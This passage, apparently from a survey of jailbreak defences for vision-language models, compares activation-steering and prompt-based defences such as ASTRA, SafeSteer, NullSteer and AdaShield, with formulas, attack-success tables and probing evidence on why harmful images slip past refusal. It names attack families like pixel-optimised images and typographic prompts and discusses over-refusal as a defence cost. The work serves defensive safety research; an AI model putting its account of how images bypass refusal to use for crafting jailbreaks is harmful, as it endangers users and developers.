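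VLM-Guard was tested on much less, only LLaVA-1.5-7B with 100 prompts per set. It cut the ASR from 34% to 6% on harmful instructions with a blank image, and from 72% to 6% on MM-Harmful Bench, whose requests need both image and text. With two kinds of safety instruction, self-reminder and goal priority, the ASR was 32% and 24% on the blank-image set but 10% and 13% on MM-Harmful Bench. VLM-Guard also lowered the rate from 15% to 4% on text without any image, so it increases refusal in general as well as repairing what the image did. The evaluation measures the fluency of replies but not whether the model still answers ordinary image questions, so it can't rule out that VLM-Guard makes the model refuse nearly everything.

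### Whether the model misses the harm or fails to refuse

Zou and colleagues argue that the image makes a harmful request register as safe. Their main evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. They trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. At the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate when captions replaced the images but only about 65% accurate with the images, where guessing would score 50%. When probes trained on the captioned prompts were tested on harmful prompts with images, they classified about 70% of them as safe.

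This error corresponded to whether the model answered or refused harmful prompts. The average image-induced shift had a cosine similarity with the safety direction above 0.7 for the harmful prompts it answered and below 0.2 for those it refused.

Wei and colleagues argue that the model detects the harm but enters a state that does not trigger refusal. They trained probes to distinguish benign prompts, harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. The probes separated all three almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. The harmful prompts that the model answered formed their own cluster, whereas they should have been among the benign prompts if the model had failed to detect the harm. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality.

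The findings conflict less than the conclusions, because the prompts differ. In Zou and colleagues' probing data, the text is harmless by itself and the image supplies the harm, as when "How to make this product?" accompanies a picture of a bomb. Wei and colleagues used prompts such as "Demonstrate how to hack into personal devices", whose text is openly harmful whatever the image shows. Wei and colleagues' probes could detect the harm from the words alone, so their results provide little evidence about whether the model would register the same harm in a picture.

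Wei and colleagues chose openly harmful text because they consider the alternative, neutral text with the harm shown in a picture, ambiguous. Neutral wording may itself weaken refusal, and a picture can hardly convey an abstract harm such as fraud. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) supports the point about wording, because a neutral prompt lowered refusal on MM-SafetyBench in every model the paper covers.

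Neither objection refutes the probe results, however. Zou and colleagues' captioned prompts have the same neutral wording as the prompts with images, so the wording cannot explain a fall from 90% to 65%. The VLM also wrote the captions, and probes could distinguish the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The model evidently got enough from the images to describe the harm when asked, even though its activation did not mark the request as harmful. In some cases it may have needed only to copy words typed in the image.

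Wei and colleagues took their benign and harmful prompts from different datasets, so the probes may have learned to distinguish the datasets rather than harmful prompts from benign ones. Zou and colleagues' data has the same flaw, but there it should have made the prompts with images easier to classify. The separation between refused and answered prompts is less affected, since both kinds came from the same collections, but it shows only that the activation predicts refusal, not that the model recognised anything.

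The warnings are more direct evidence, but the list of phrases used to find them also matches ordinary language. One entry, "it is essential to", introduces advice on covering one's tracks after a hack in the sample answer that Wei and colleagues print. That answer ends with a statement that hacking is illegal, but the model could have written this in response to its own preceding paragraphs, without recognising the harm before it began answering. Several of the phrases also appear on Zou and colleagues' list of refusals, so a sentence that counts as a safe response in their paper can count in Wei and colleagues' as evidence that the model knowingly complied with a harmful request.

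Each account has some support from the kind of prompt associated with the other. Wei and colleagues found warnings in answers to requests conveyed through images too. *VLM-GUARD* plots openly harmful and harmless questions as distinct groups that blur together when a blank image is added. The plot has only two dimensions, however, and a probe that uses all 4,096 might still separate the harmful questions from the harmless ones.

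JRS-Rem's success does not settle the dispute either. Removing the jailbreak component cut the ASR on HADES from 84.9% to 12.4%, while an edit of equal size along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Adding the component to prompts that the model had refused turned up to 80.1% of them into jailbreaks. These results show that the direction affects refusal, but steering can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from a restored refusal whether the model had recognised the harm.

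Both failures probably occur. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten VLMs on every combination of eight image conditions and three types of query, and found that refusal depended mainly on the text. Five of the models refused more than 90% of openly harmful queries whatever the image. With a neutral query, refusal rates ranged from 10 to 93% for natural harmful images and from 61 to 100% for images of harmful text. This suggests that models detect harm more readily in written words than in pictures, as Zou and colleagues' account would predict.

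Qwen2.5-VL-7B behaved more as Wei and colleagues would expect. It refused 90.7% of openly harmful queries when they were given as text alone, but 76.9% when they came with a harmful image. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image first, so the image may have changed how it interpreted a request whose harm was still plain in the text.

### A test that would separate the two accounts

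A decisive test would keep the harmful goal fixed, present it as text, as typed words in an image and as a picture, and measure recognition separately from refusal. *MMJailBench* (2026) has a suitable design. It contains 272 harmful intents in nine domains and holds each one constant while varying the prompt's framing, the image's content and the part of the input that carries the instruction.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) offers a way to score responses separately on whether they show awareness of the specific hazard and whether they withhold the requested help. Helping despite awareness is "informed compliance", and helping without it is "deflection". Successful jailbreaks should mostly be informed compliance if Wei and colleagues are right about image-borne harm, or deflection if Zou and colleagues are right. The scheme also identifies "blind refusal", in which the model declines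 without showing that it understands why. An ordinary refusal rate would count this as a success for the defence.

A warning may come from what the model has already written, so the test also needs a measurement before the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues' separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in text models could provide that measurement. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and it also tracks both through the response.

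Researchers could calibrate the harmfulness and refusal directions on text, then measure the model's activations along them when an image carries the harmful part of the same request. A harmfulness reading as low as that of a benign request would indicate that the model had missed the harm. A high harmfulness reading with a low refusal reading would indicate that the model had recognised the harm but failed to refuse.

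They could then restore only the harmfulness component. This should bring back refusal if the model had not detected the harm, but change little if it had. They would also have to run the same procedure on harmless requests with similar images, to check that the edit restores recognition of harm and does not simply make the model refuse.

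## Steering only when needed, or within a restricted subspace

JRS-Rem intervenes on a prompt only when enough of the prompt's shift points along the jailbreak direction. Other methods make this kind of restraint central. ASTRA, Risk-adaptive Activation Steering and SafeSteer adjust the steering strength for each prompt. NullSteer confines steering to directions that harmless prompts don't use, and SPO-VLM trains the steering vector itself to do less damage.

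### Why one fixed push is too blunt

The simplest way to steer is to subtract the same vector from every activation, whatever the request:

h′ = h − α v̂

Here v̂ is a unit vector in a harmful direction and α is the steering strength. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) tested this method on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL. The steering defended against attacks but also lowered the models' MM-Vet scores, because it was applied equally to harmless questions and jailbreaks.

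Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can greatly lower a model's benchmark score. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows this in an experiment that used a short safety text instead of a vector. Adding the text to every prompt cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's average attack success rate (ASR) from 62.8% to 21.2%, but its MM-Vet score fell from 28.1 to 9.2. When a classifier restricted the text to prompts that looked harmful, the ASR stayed at 21.2% and the MM-Vet score recovered to 27.8.

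*Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2025) traces the problem to the model's failure to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Park and Choi asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" with images of harmless objects, such as chairs, and of weapons and explosives. The model tended to answer in both cases, and adding a safety prompt moved it towards refusing in both.

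A single direction can also miss attacks that differ from those used to find it. Vectors that Wang and colleagues built from text jailbreaks barely changed Qwen2-VL's ASR on manipulated images. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SCANS, a steering method designed for text models, stopped 278 of 280 prompts from seven test sets but none of the 40 in the eighth. One request may also involve several kinds of harm. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), which deals with text models, therefore estimates a risk for each harm category and combines the categories' directions according to those risks.

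### ASTRA: a push proportional to the harmful component

ASTRA, Wang and colleagues' method, takes its direction from images that an attacker has optimised pixel by pixel. They start with 16 ordinary photographs and repeatedly adjust the pixels of each to make harmful output more likely. They then locate the parts of each image responsible for the jailbreak:

1. Hide a random subset of the image tokens, pair the image with a harmful instruction, and measure the probability of a reply that begins with "Sure". Repeat this 96 times.
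2. Fit a linear model that predicts the logarithm of this probability from which tokens were visible. A token's weight estimates how much it contributes to the jailbreak.
3. Mask the 15 tokens with the largest weights. Subtract the last-token activation for the masked image from that for the full image, with an empty user message so that the result doesn't depend on a particular question.
4. Average these differences over the images to get the steering vector v.

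The strength of the push depends on the angle between the current activation and v. Activations for all kinds of input cluster around a point far from zero, so their angles with v would be nearly the same. Wang and colleagues therefore first subtract h₀, the average activation while the model describes 21 ordinary photographs:

c = cos(h − h₀, v)

h′ = h − α max(c, 0) ‖h‖ v̂

If the cosine c is zero or negative, ASTRA changes nothing. Otherwise, it subtracts a vector whose length grows with c. With α = 7, even a cosine of 0.1 gives a vector 0.7 times as long as the activation. ASTRA edits the activations of the reply's tokens as the model generates them and leaves the prompt's activations unchanged.

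The table gives the results, with ASR in percent. The first two ASR columns cover images optimised under four limits on how far each pixel may change. The next column shows the vector's results on a different kind of attack, MM-SafetyBench's combined images.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, ASTRA | MM-SafetyBench ASR, before and after | MM-Vet, before and after | α for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
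| MiniGPT-4-13B | 44.6–53.6 | 9.1–15.5 | 43.3 → 8.8 | 19.4 → 20.6 | 7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.3–76.4 | 5.0–18.2 | 61.3 → 40.0 | 49.1 → 48.7 | 7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.8–56.4 | 4.6–13.6 | 55.0 → 25.0 | 32.6 → 30.6 | 10 or 15 |

On MMBench, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.7 points. The added time was at most 0.6 milliseconds per token.

Wang and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks eventually pass through a common harmful direction. The results for MiniGPT-4 fit this better than those for Qwen2-VL, which still answered 40% of the requests with combined images. When the image contained only typed words, Qwen2-VL's attack success rate fell just from 38.8% to 33.8%. Much of what the vector captures in Qwen2-VL seems specific to manipulated pixels.

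Wang and colleagues used layer 20 for the 13B models and layer 14 for the 7B model. They tuned α for each model on separate validation data, and for LLaVA they raised it from 10 to 15 when the attacker could change pixels without limit. In the main comparison, they built each vector from images attacked under the same pixel limit as the test images. A defender would not know that limit, but most vectors also worked against images attacked under other limits.

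Both the choice of tokens and the subtraction of h₀ matter. On Qwen2-VL under the tightest pixel limit, the attack success rate was 6.1% with the full method, 46.8% with a vector computed from the whole image, and 50.0% without subtracting h₀. A random vector left the rate at 64.6%, but this is weak evidence that the direction matters, because a random vector is almost perpendicular to any activation, so c is close to zero and the formula barely changes the activation.

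When attackers knew the defence and optimised their images against it, ASTRA still lowered their success rate, but by much less, particularly on Qwen2-VL.

### Risk-adaptive Activation Steering: estimating the risk first

ASTRA estimates risk from the activation it is about to edit. Park and Choi consider that activation unreliable when the harm is in an image, because the model attends too little to the relevant part of the image. Their method, Risk-adaptive Activation Steering, rewrites the prompt to get a better estimate, then steers the activations for the original prompt. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version, MoRAS.

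In the first stage, the VLM writes a brief description of the image, which the method adds to the query along with a safety prompt, keeping the image. For the question about making the pictured item, the description made activations for safe and dangerous objects easier to separate. A safety prompt alone did not, and removing the image made separation harder again. The question's wording was identical for both kinds of object, so this is further evidence for Zou and colleagues' view that an activation can fail to reflect harm shown in a picture.

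The second stage generates the first three tokens of a reply to the rewritten prompt and compares them with the openings of typical refusals. To obtain these, the researchers average the last-layer activations at each reply position when the model answers harmful text queries. The similarity is

S = cos(Σ γⁿ⁻¹ yₙ, Σ γⁿ⁻¹ ȳₙ)

where yₙ contains the probabilities of every possible nth token, ȳₙ contains those for the average refusal, and γ, between 0 and 1, gives earlier tokens more weight. A sigmoid function turns S into a risk between 0 and 1:

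r = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(S − S_b)))

The baseline S_b is the score S at which the risk r is 0.5. Park and Choi set it to the average score of unsafe prompts, so a typical unsafe prompt gets a risk of only about 0.5. MoRAS sets it to the average score over a general calibration set. The slope a is set so that r is close to 1 when S is 1.

The last stage moves the original prompt's final-layer activation h towards the average refusal activation μ:

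h′ = h + r (μ − h)

The activation is unchanged at r = 0 and becomes μ at r = 1, where the reply begins like an average refusal. The method therefore works much like a detector attached to a standard refusal, and its quality depends mostly on the detector.

Park and colleagues criticise ASTRA and similar methods because they require tuning the strength, and often the layer, for each model. MoRAS always edits the last layer and sets its strength from the risk, but it still needs calibration to find S_b. They tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer-2.5. On LLaVA-1.5-7B they claim an average ASR reduction of 19.4%, 1.6 times the speed and 126.6 times less preparation, all relative to earlier inference-time defences, not to the undefended model. Captioning the image and generating trial tokens must still add some time compared with using no defence.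 They also claim that MoRAS preserves utility, and the risk scores for MM-Vet's harmless questions were mostly low. However, these questions rarely resemble dangerous requests, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

### SafeSteer: a classifier and a safety subspace

SafeSteer computes a new vector for each prompt. It processes the prompt with and without a safety prefix, such as one beginning "As an AI assistant", and subtracts the activations:

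v_raw = h(with prefix) − h(without prefix)

Zeng and colleagues regard this difference as a noisy version of a safety direction. To clean it, they collect such differences in advance from malicious and benign prompts and apply singular value decomposition. The leading five directions, the columns of a matrix B, span what they call the safety subspace. SafeSteer amplifies the part of v_raw inside this subspace and weakens the rest:

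v = γ₁ BBᵀ v_raw + γ₂ (v_raw − BBᵀ v_raw), with γ₁ > 1 and γ₂ < 1

A small neural network then reads the last token's activations from several late layers and estimates the probability p that the prompt is malicious. The edit, at one layer and for the first 30 tokens of the reply on LLaVA, is

h′ = h + α₀ (2p − 1) ‖h‖ v̂

SafeSteer does nothing when p is 0.5. When p is close to 1 and α₀ is 1, it adds a vector of the same length as the activation and applies the safety prefix. Below 0.5 the sign reverses, so the method pushes apparently harmless prompts away from safety, which Zeng and colleagues intend to make answers more informative. If the classifier scores a harmful prompt below 0.5, SafeSteer would therefore push the model towards compliance.

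The evaluation covered three 7B models on 40 illegal-activity prompts from MM-SafetyBench in eight forms, including a blank image, FigStep, HADES and optimised images, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Average ASR, no defence | ASTRA | SafeSteer | MM-Vet, no defence | ASTRA | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.8 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 28.1 | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 25.6 | 22.5 | 1.8 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 23.0 |
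| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.4 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 52.6 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

One attack, UMK, greatly raises the undefended averages for the last two models. It succeeded on 39 of 40 prompts against MiniGPT-4 and on all 40 against Qwen2.5-VL, where no other attack succeeded on more than 12. SafeSteer reduced UMK's successes to zero on MiniGPT-4 and one on Qwen2.5-VL.

The subspace contributes little to the safety gain. On LLaVA, adding the prefix under the classifier's control cut successful attacks from 201 to 68 of 320. Adding the raw vector reduced them to 43, cleaning the vector in the subspace reduced them to 35, and scaling the strength by p reduced them to 19. The cleaning improved utility more than safety, raising the MM-Vet score from 28.0 to 29.7.

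The defence depends on its classifier, which separated jailbreaks from MM-Vet questions with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But a question about a chart looks nothing like a jailbreak. Zeng and colleagues don't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a classifier is most likely to cause over-refusal.

SafeSteer lengthened LLaVA's average response time on MM-Vet from 1.71 to 2.05 seconds. On malicious prompts it shortened the time from 4.26 to 2.42 seconds, probably because refusals are brief. Zeng and colleagues chose the layer, strength and number of edited tokens by comparing results on LLaVA. They present a strength of 1 as right for that model, not for all three models.

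### NullSteer and what its guarantee covers

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, try to rule out harm to ordinary use mathematically. They collect activations from harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b. The null space consists of all directions perpendicular to every one of these columns. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation in that space, so P H_b = 0. NullSteer then makes the edit

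h′ = h + λ Δ P h

where Δ is a matrix fitted to produce refusals and λ is the strength. The guarantee follows in one line. If h is any weighted sum of the calibration activations, h = H_b w, then P h = 0 and h′ = h, whatever Δ is. The model treats such a prompt exactly as it did before.

Suppose the harmless calibration activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The projection P then keeps only the third coordinate. A harmful prompt at (4, 1, 4) projects to (0, 0, 4) and gets a push. A new harmless prompt at (2, 3, 0) projects to zero and gets none. But a harmless prompt at (2, 3, 1) projects to (0, 0, 1) and gets a quarter of the harmful prompt's push, because the guarantee doesn't cover it.

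The protection therefore depends on new harmless prompts staying within the span of the calibration examples. If there are few examples, their span covers a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions, so nearly every new prompt will fall partly outside it. Many varied examples may span the whole space, which leaves no exact null space in which to steer. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat directions along which harmless activations vary very little as part of the null space. P H_b is then only close to zero, so the guarantee is approximate and depends on the cut-off for how much variation is allowed.

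It is unclear which situation applies in their experiments. They state that utility levels off at about eight harmless activations, which would span at most eight dimensions. But their argument for computing P efficiently assumes far more examples than dimensions. If eight is right, the guarantee covers hardly any new prompts, and the good utility scores must have another cause.

The defence also works only if harmful activations extend outside the harmless span. If an attacker found an image that kept the activation inside that span, the defence would have no effect.

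To fit Δ, Zhu and colleagues minimise

‖ΔPH_m − R‖² + α‖ΔP‖² + β‖ΔPH_m − V‖²

H_m holds activations from malicious prompts, R holds activations from refusals, and V holds harmful directions obtained by masking image tokens, much as in ASTRA. The first term makes the edit resemble a refusal, and the second keeps it small. The paper describes the third as discouraging harmful directions, but minimising it makes the edit more like V. The printed solution has the same sign problem, and it also moves β into the penalty on size, which doesn't follow from the objective. Without the refusal term, the ASR on MiniGPT-4 was only 8.6%, compared with 7.3% for the full method. Steering towards harmful directions would be unlikely to keep the ASR that low, so the experiments probably used the opposite sign.

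NullSteer's test used the same models, attacks and layers as ASTRA's main test. Its ASR was 7.3–13.6% on MiniGPT-4-13B, 4.2–15.8% on Qwen2-VL-7B and 3.2–11.5% on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Every rate was lower than ASTRA's, but by at most 2.5 points, or about three of the 110 test prompts. Like ASTRA, NullSteer is weak against MM-SafetyBench's combined images, and Qwen2-VL with NullSteer still answered 38.5% of those requests. MM-Vet scores rose from 19.4 to 21.1 on MiniGPT-4, fell from 32.6 to 31.2 on LLaVA and hardly changed on Qwen2-VL. NullSteer added less than 0.4 milliseconds per token. The best steering strength on MiniGPT-4 was about 5.

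Zhu and colleagues also measured over-refusal directly with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

| Model | XSTest score, no defence | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.5 |

Neither defence increased over-refusal on XSTest. This is good evidence for ASTRA's way of limiting steering, but little evidence that a null-space constraint is necessary. XSTest's requests are text, so the result may not extend to harmless questions about alarming pictures.

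### SPO-VLM: training the vector

*Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a difference of means as a starting point, but not as the final direction. Its method, SPO-VLM, first computes a difference-of-means vector from each of three datasets of toxic or harmful prompts and adds the three vectors with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the combined vector v while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each training example has a text prompt, an image, a desired response r_T and an undesired response r_O. The method measures how far v raises the probability of the desired response compared with the undesired one:

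π(r_T | h + v) / π(r_T | h) − π(r_O | h + v) / π(r_O | h)

Here π is the probability of the whole response. Training uses a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that combines this quantity with a reward for low toxicity and for agreement between the image and its caption. PPO also clips large changes to stabilise training.

The published equations have problems here too. The reward for agreement is *minus* the cosine between the image's and the caption's representations, so a closer match gets a lower reward. The quantity above is zero when v has no effect, but the method clips it to a range around 1, which is the neutral value for an ordinary PPO ratio.

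| Model | AdvBench ASR, before and after | Anthropic harmful prompts, ASR before and after | MM-Vet, before and after | MME, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 19.2 → 4.8 | 73.5 → 3.2 | 32.6 → 31.1 | 1,742 → 1,370 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75.0 → 6.4 | 55.2 → 4.5 | 49.1 → 49.8 | 1,630 → 1,753 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.8 → 4.4 | 74.0 → 12.2 | 28.6 → 20.2 | 1,560 → 1,489 |

Safety improved on all three models, but the effect on utility varied. Qwen2-VL's scores did not drop on these two tests, while LLaVA's MM-Vet score fell by more than a quarter. On Qwen2-VL, the untrained vector already lowered the AdvBench ASR to 11.0% and the other ASR to 5.1%, so training accounts for a small part of the gain. Wu and colleagues used the same layers as ASTRA and set the strength to 10 for LLaVA and 7 for the other models. They did not measure over-refusal or added time.

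### Comparing the methods through ASTRA

SafeSteer, NullSteer and SPO-VLM all use ASTRA as a baseline, but they are hard to compare through it because the papers report different results for ASTRA. The table shows MM-Vet scores without a defence and with ASTRA. Zeng and colleagues used the 7B versions of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, and Qwen2.5-VL instead of Qwen2-VL.

| Model family | Wang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
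|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 19.4 → 20.6 | 32.6 → 17.7 | 23.3 → 19.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.6 → 30.6 | 28.6 → 14.9 | 28.1 → 25.3 |
| Qwen | 49.1 → 48.7 | 49.1 → 48.7 | 52.6 → 50.1 |

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, ASTRA lowers the MM-Vet score by about two points in its inventors Wang and colleagues' test, but by nearly fourteen in Wu and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues used only 100 MM-Vet questions, which explains some variation but hardly this much. On Qwen2-VL, the two papers' scores match to the second decimal, so Wu and colleagues probably copied them. Wu and colleagues also report that ASTRA reduces Qwen2-VL's MME score from 1,630 to 685, which is hard to reconcile with an almost unchanged MM-Vet score. SPO-VLM's advantage in utility is therefore doubtful.

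NullSteer's comparison avoids this disagreement only because its baseline figures for attacks match those in ASTRA's paper to the last decimal. Zhu and colleagues seem to have reused ASTRA's figures. That is reasonable if the test conditions are identical, but it means their paper doesn't independently confirm ASTRA's safety results.

SafeSteer provides a more independent test, with different attacks and a different judge. On LLaVA, twelve fewer attacks out of 320 succeed against SafeSteer than against ASTRA, and nine of those twelve are from HADES. The gap is much larger on MiniGPT-4, mostly because ASTRA had almost no effect against FigStep and UMK. This supports the view that a vector built from one kind of attack can fail against another. ASTRA's performance also depends on its steering strength, which the ASTRA paper tuned for each model, so a comparison that tuned the strength less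 carefully would underestimate ASTRA.

We can't use these results to rank SafeSteer, NullSteer and SPO-VLM against each other. ASTRA's ASR is 9.7% in one paper and 9.1% in another, but these figures come from different model sizes, prompts and judges, so a method that beats one wouldn't necessarily beat the other. None of the three papers includes CMRM, ShiftDC or JRS-Rem as a baseline. Yin and colleagues tested a simple gate in their audit, but it has no trained classifier or null-space constraint, so its results can't replace the missing comparison.

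## Using an instruction instead of a vector

Unlike steering, adding a warning to the prompt works even with models offered only as a web service, and it requires no calibration or choice of layer. A defender can also try a warning written for one model on another, whereas a steering vector can't be added to a model whose activations have a different length. Steering is therefore worth the extra work only if it does better than a warning.

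### AdaShield

Zou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both compared their steering methods with AdaShield, a defence that consists entirely of text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaShield*, designed it for attacks that put harmful words or objects in the image, such as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and not for images optimised pixel by pixel. The fixed version puts the same prompt before every request. It tells the model to:

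1. look through the image for text or objects that suggest harmful activity;
2. consider the image and the request together;
3. answer "I am sorry" if the content is unethical, illegal or dangerous;
4. otherwise carry out the request "safely and correctly".

The last two instructions have large effects. When the researchers replaced "I am sorry" with a general order not to engage, the attack success rate (ASR) on MM-SafetyBench rose from 24.4% to 64.6% on LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 16.1% to 74.7% on CogVLM, another VLM. Some of this rise may come from the scoring, which searched replies for phrases such as "I am sorry", the words the full prompt tells the model to use. Dropping the fourth instruction lowered CogVLM's MM-Vet score from 45.9 to 14.3, presumably because the model refused many ordinary questions.

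The researchers also had a GPT model judge whether each reply really addressed the malicious request. The table gives the ASR based on those judgements, in percent, and MM-Vet scores. Each cell shows the results with no defence, the fixed prompt and the adaptive version of AdaShield.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench ASR | FigStep ASR | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 67.7 / 20.6 / 15.4 | 87.2 / 35.6 / 22.3 | 36.8 / 35.2 / 36.3 |
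| CogVLM | 71.8 / 9.1 / 1.4 | 62.7 / 0 / 0 | 50.0 / 45.9 / 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B | 23.9 / 0 / 0 | 3.3 / 0 / 0 | 14.8 / 1.4 / 13.9 |

On MiniGPT-v2, the fixed prompt stopped every attack but left the model almost useless for ordinary questions.

The adaptive version uses a second language model, Vicuna-13B, to write better prompts. Vicuna receives a prompt that failed and the harmful reply that followed, and revises the prompt until the target model refuses. Prompts that also work on validation examples go into a pool, each stored with the request that led to it. For a new request, the defender finds the most similar stored request and uses its prompt, or adds no prompt if the similarity is below 0.7.

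Most of the safety gain over the fixed prompt comes from the rewriting, and the rest comes from the matching. LLaVA's ASR on MM-SafetyBench, measured by the phrase search, was 24.4% with the fixed prompt, 18.2% with prompts picked at random from the pool, and 15.2% with matched prompts. The pool also works on other models, but less well than prompts developed on those models. CogVLM's ASR was 7.3% with prompts developed on LLaVA and 1.4% with its own.

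The similarity threshold leaves ordinary questions alone, but MM-Vet is an easy test of this because the attacks use a few stock sentences, such as a request to fill in an empty numbered list, which look nothing like MM-Vet's questions. Some of the rewritten prompts are also tailored to MM-SafetyBench. One names the "Financial_Advice" scenario and requires every reply about finance to start with "I am sorry". This scores well because the benchmark counts financial advice as a failure, but it would be a poor rule for a real assistant. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) instead uses a classifier to select guidance for the type of harm and determine whether to block the request, reframe it or pass it on.

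Other researchers have confirmed that AdaShield reduces harmful answers. *MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested it on six models, and their average ASR on MM-SafetyBench fell by 18.7 points to 3.5% with the fixed prompt and by 20.2 points to 2.0% with the adaptive version. In Zou and colleagues' tests, AdaShield was nearly as safe as ShiftDC. On questions with combined images in the eight clearly harmful scenarios, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 13.1% with AdaShield and 10.3% with ShiftDC.

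AdaShield and ShiftDC differed more in their effect on ordinary use than in how many attacks they stopped. AdaShield lowered Qwen-VL-7B's MM-Vet score from 40.9 to 29.1, while ShiftDC lowered it only to 39.7. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AdaShield lowered the score from 30.5 to 27.2, while ShiftDC hardly changed it. These results suggest that ShiftDC's main advantage over a prompt is that it does less damage to ordinary performance. JRS-Rem, however, also clearly beat AdaShield on safety in three of the four comparisons by Wei and colleagues.

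### What a safety prompt does to activations

To see how AdaShield works, Zou and colleagues subtracted the activation without the defensive prompt from the activation with it. They then compared the difference with their safety direction, which points from unsafe to safe. The cosine similarity was negative at most layers for both harmful and harmless requests, so the prompt pushes both towards the unsafe side. This would explain why defensive prompts cause over-refusal, since a harmless request that moves far enough ends up among the harmful ones and the model refuses it. ShiftDC avoids this problem by removing only the safety component that the image added.

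*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in eight text-only chat models. The researchers wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with matching verbs and similar lengths, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The models' activations already separated the two kinds of question without a safety prompt, and adding one did not make the separation noticeably clearer. The three safety prompts tested moved the activations for both kinds in similar directions, towards a higher probability of refusal.

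The official Llama 2 safety prompt cut the share of harmful questions that Vicuna answered from 21% to 5%, but raised the share of harmless questions that it refused from 1% to 8%. Llama-2-chat answered none of the harmful questions even without the prompt, so adding it only raised refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

Zou and colleagues believe that defensive prompts help a VLM identify unsafe requests. The text results suggest a simpler explanation, that the prompt makes the model more likely to refuse any request, safe or unsafe. The negative cosines fit both explanations, because the safety direction may reflect refusal as much as harm.

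Zheng and colleagues used this finding to improve the prompts. They replaced the words of a safety prompt with trainable vectors and minimised

L = −l log σ(f(x_θ) − f(x₀)) − (1 − l) log(1 − σ(f(x_θ) − f(x₀)))

Here x₀ is the activation with the original prompt, x_θ is the activation with the trained prompt, f is a score that rises with the probability of refusal, and σ is the sigmoid function. The label l is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, so training raises the refusal score for harmful questions and lowers it for harmless ones. Training that started from the Llama 2 prompt reduced compliance with harmful requests in AdvBench from 10.3% to 1.4%. However, the training requires access to the model's internals, so the method loses the main advantage of a prompt.

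### Telling the model to ignore the image

Unlike AdaShield's instruction, which tells the model to examine the image, the one in the audit tells it to disregard the image. Yin and colleagues wrote a plain version, "Ignore the image", and an emphatic one, which opens with the label "CRITICAL SYSTEM" in brackets and says the model "MUST" ignore the image. They tested whether either version returned LLaVA-1.5-7B to its text-only state. The table gives the results for 63 jailbreak prompts at layer 16. The last column compares the remaining difference from the text-only activation with the average image-induced shift.

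| Condition | Refusal rate | Distance from text-only activation | Cosine with average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, no instruction | 15.9% | 20.1 | 0.62 |
| Image, plain instruction | 14.3% | 22.3 | 0.45 |
| Image, emphatic instruction | 22.2% | 24.1 | 0.37 |

Both versions of the instruction moved the activation further from the text-only state. The activation's extent along the average shift, roughly estimated by multiplying the distance by the cosine, fell from 12.5 without an instruction to 10.0 with the plain version and 8.9 with the emphatic one. The instruction therefore seems to counteract a small part of the image's usual effect while adding a larger change in other directions.

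Some of that added change is unavoidable because the text-only prompt used for comparison doesn't contain the instruction, and extra words would move the last token's activation even without an image. A fairer test would add the instruction to both versions of the prompt. The measurement also covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B, where neither wording restored much refusal, so it can't explain why the emphatic instruction works so well on some other models.

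The next table shows refusal rates on jailbreak prompts for all five models. Each range covers a model's three cells. An instruction isn't tied to a layer, so these cells differ only because they use different samples of prompts.

| Model | No instruction | Plain | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16–19% | 14–17% | 22–28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22% | 15% | 31% |
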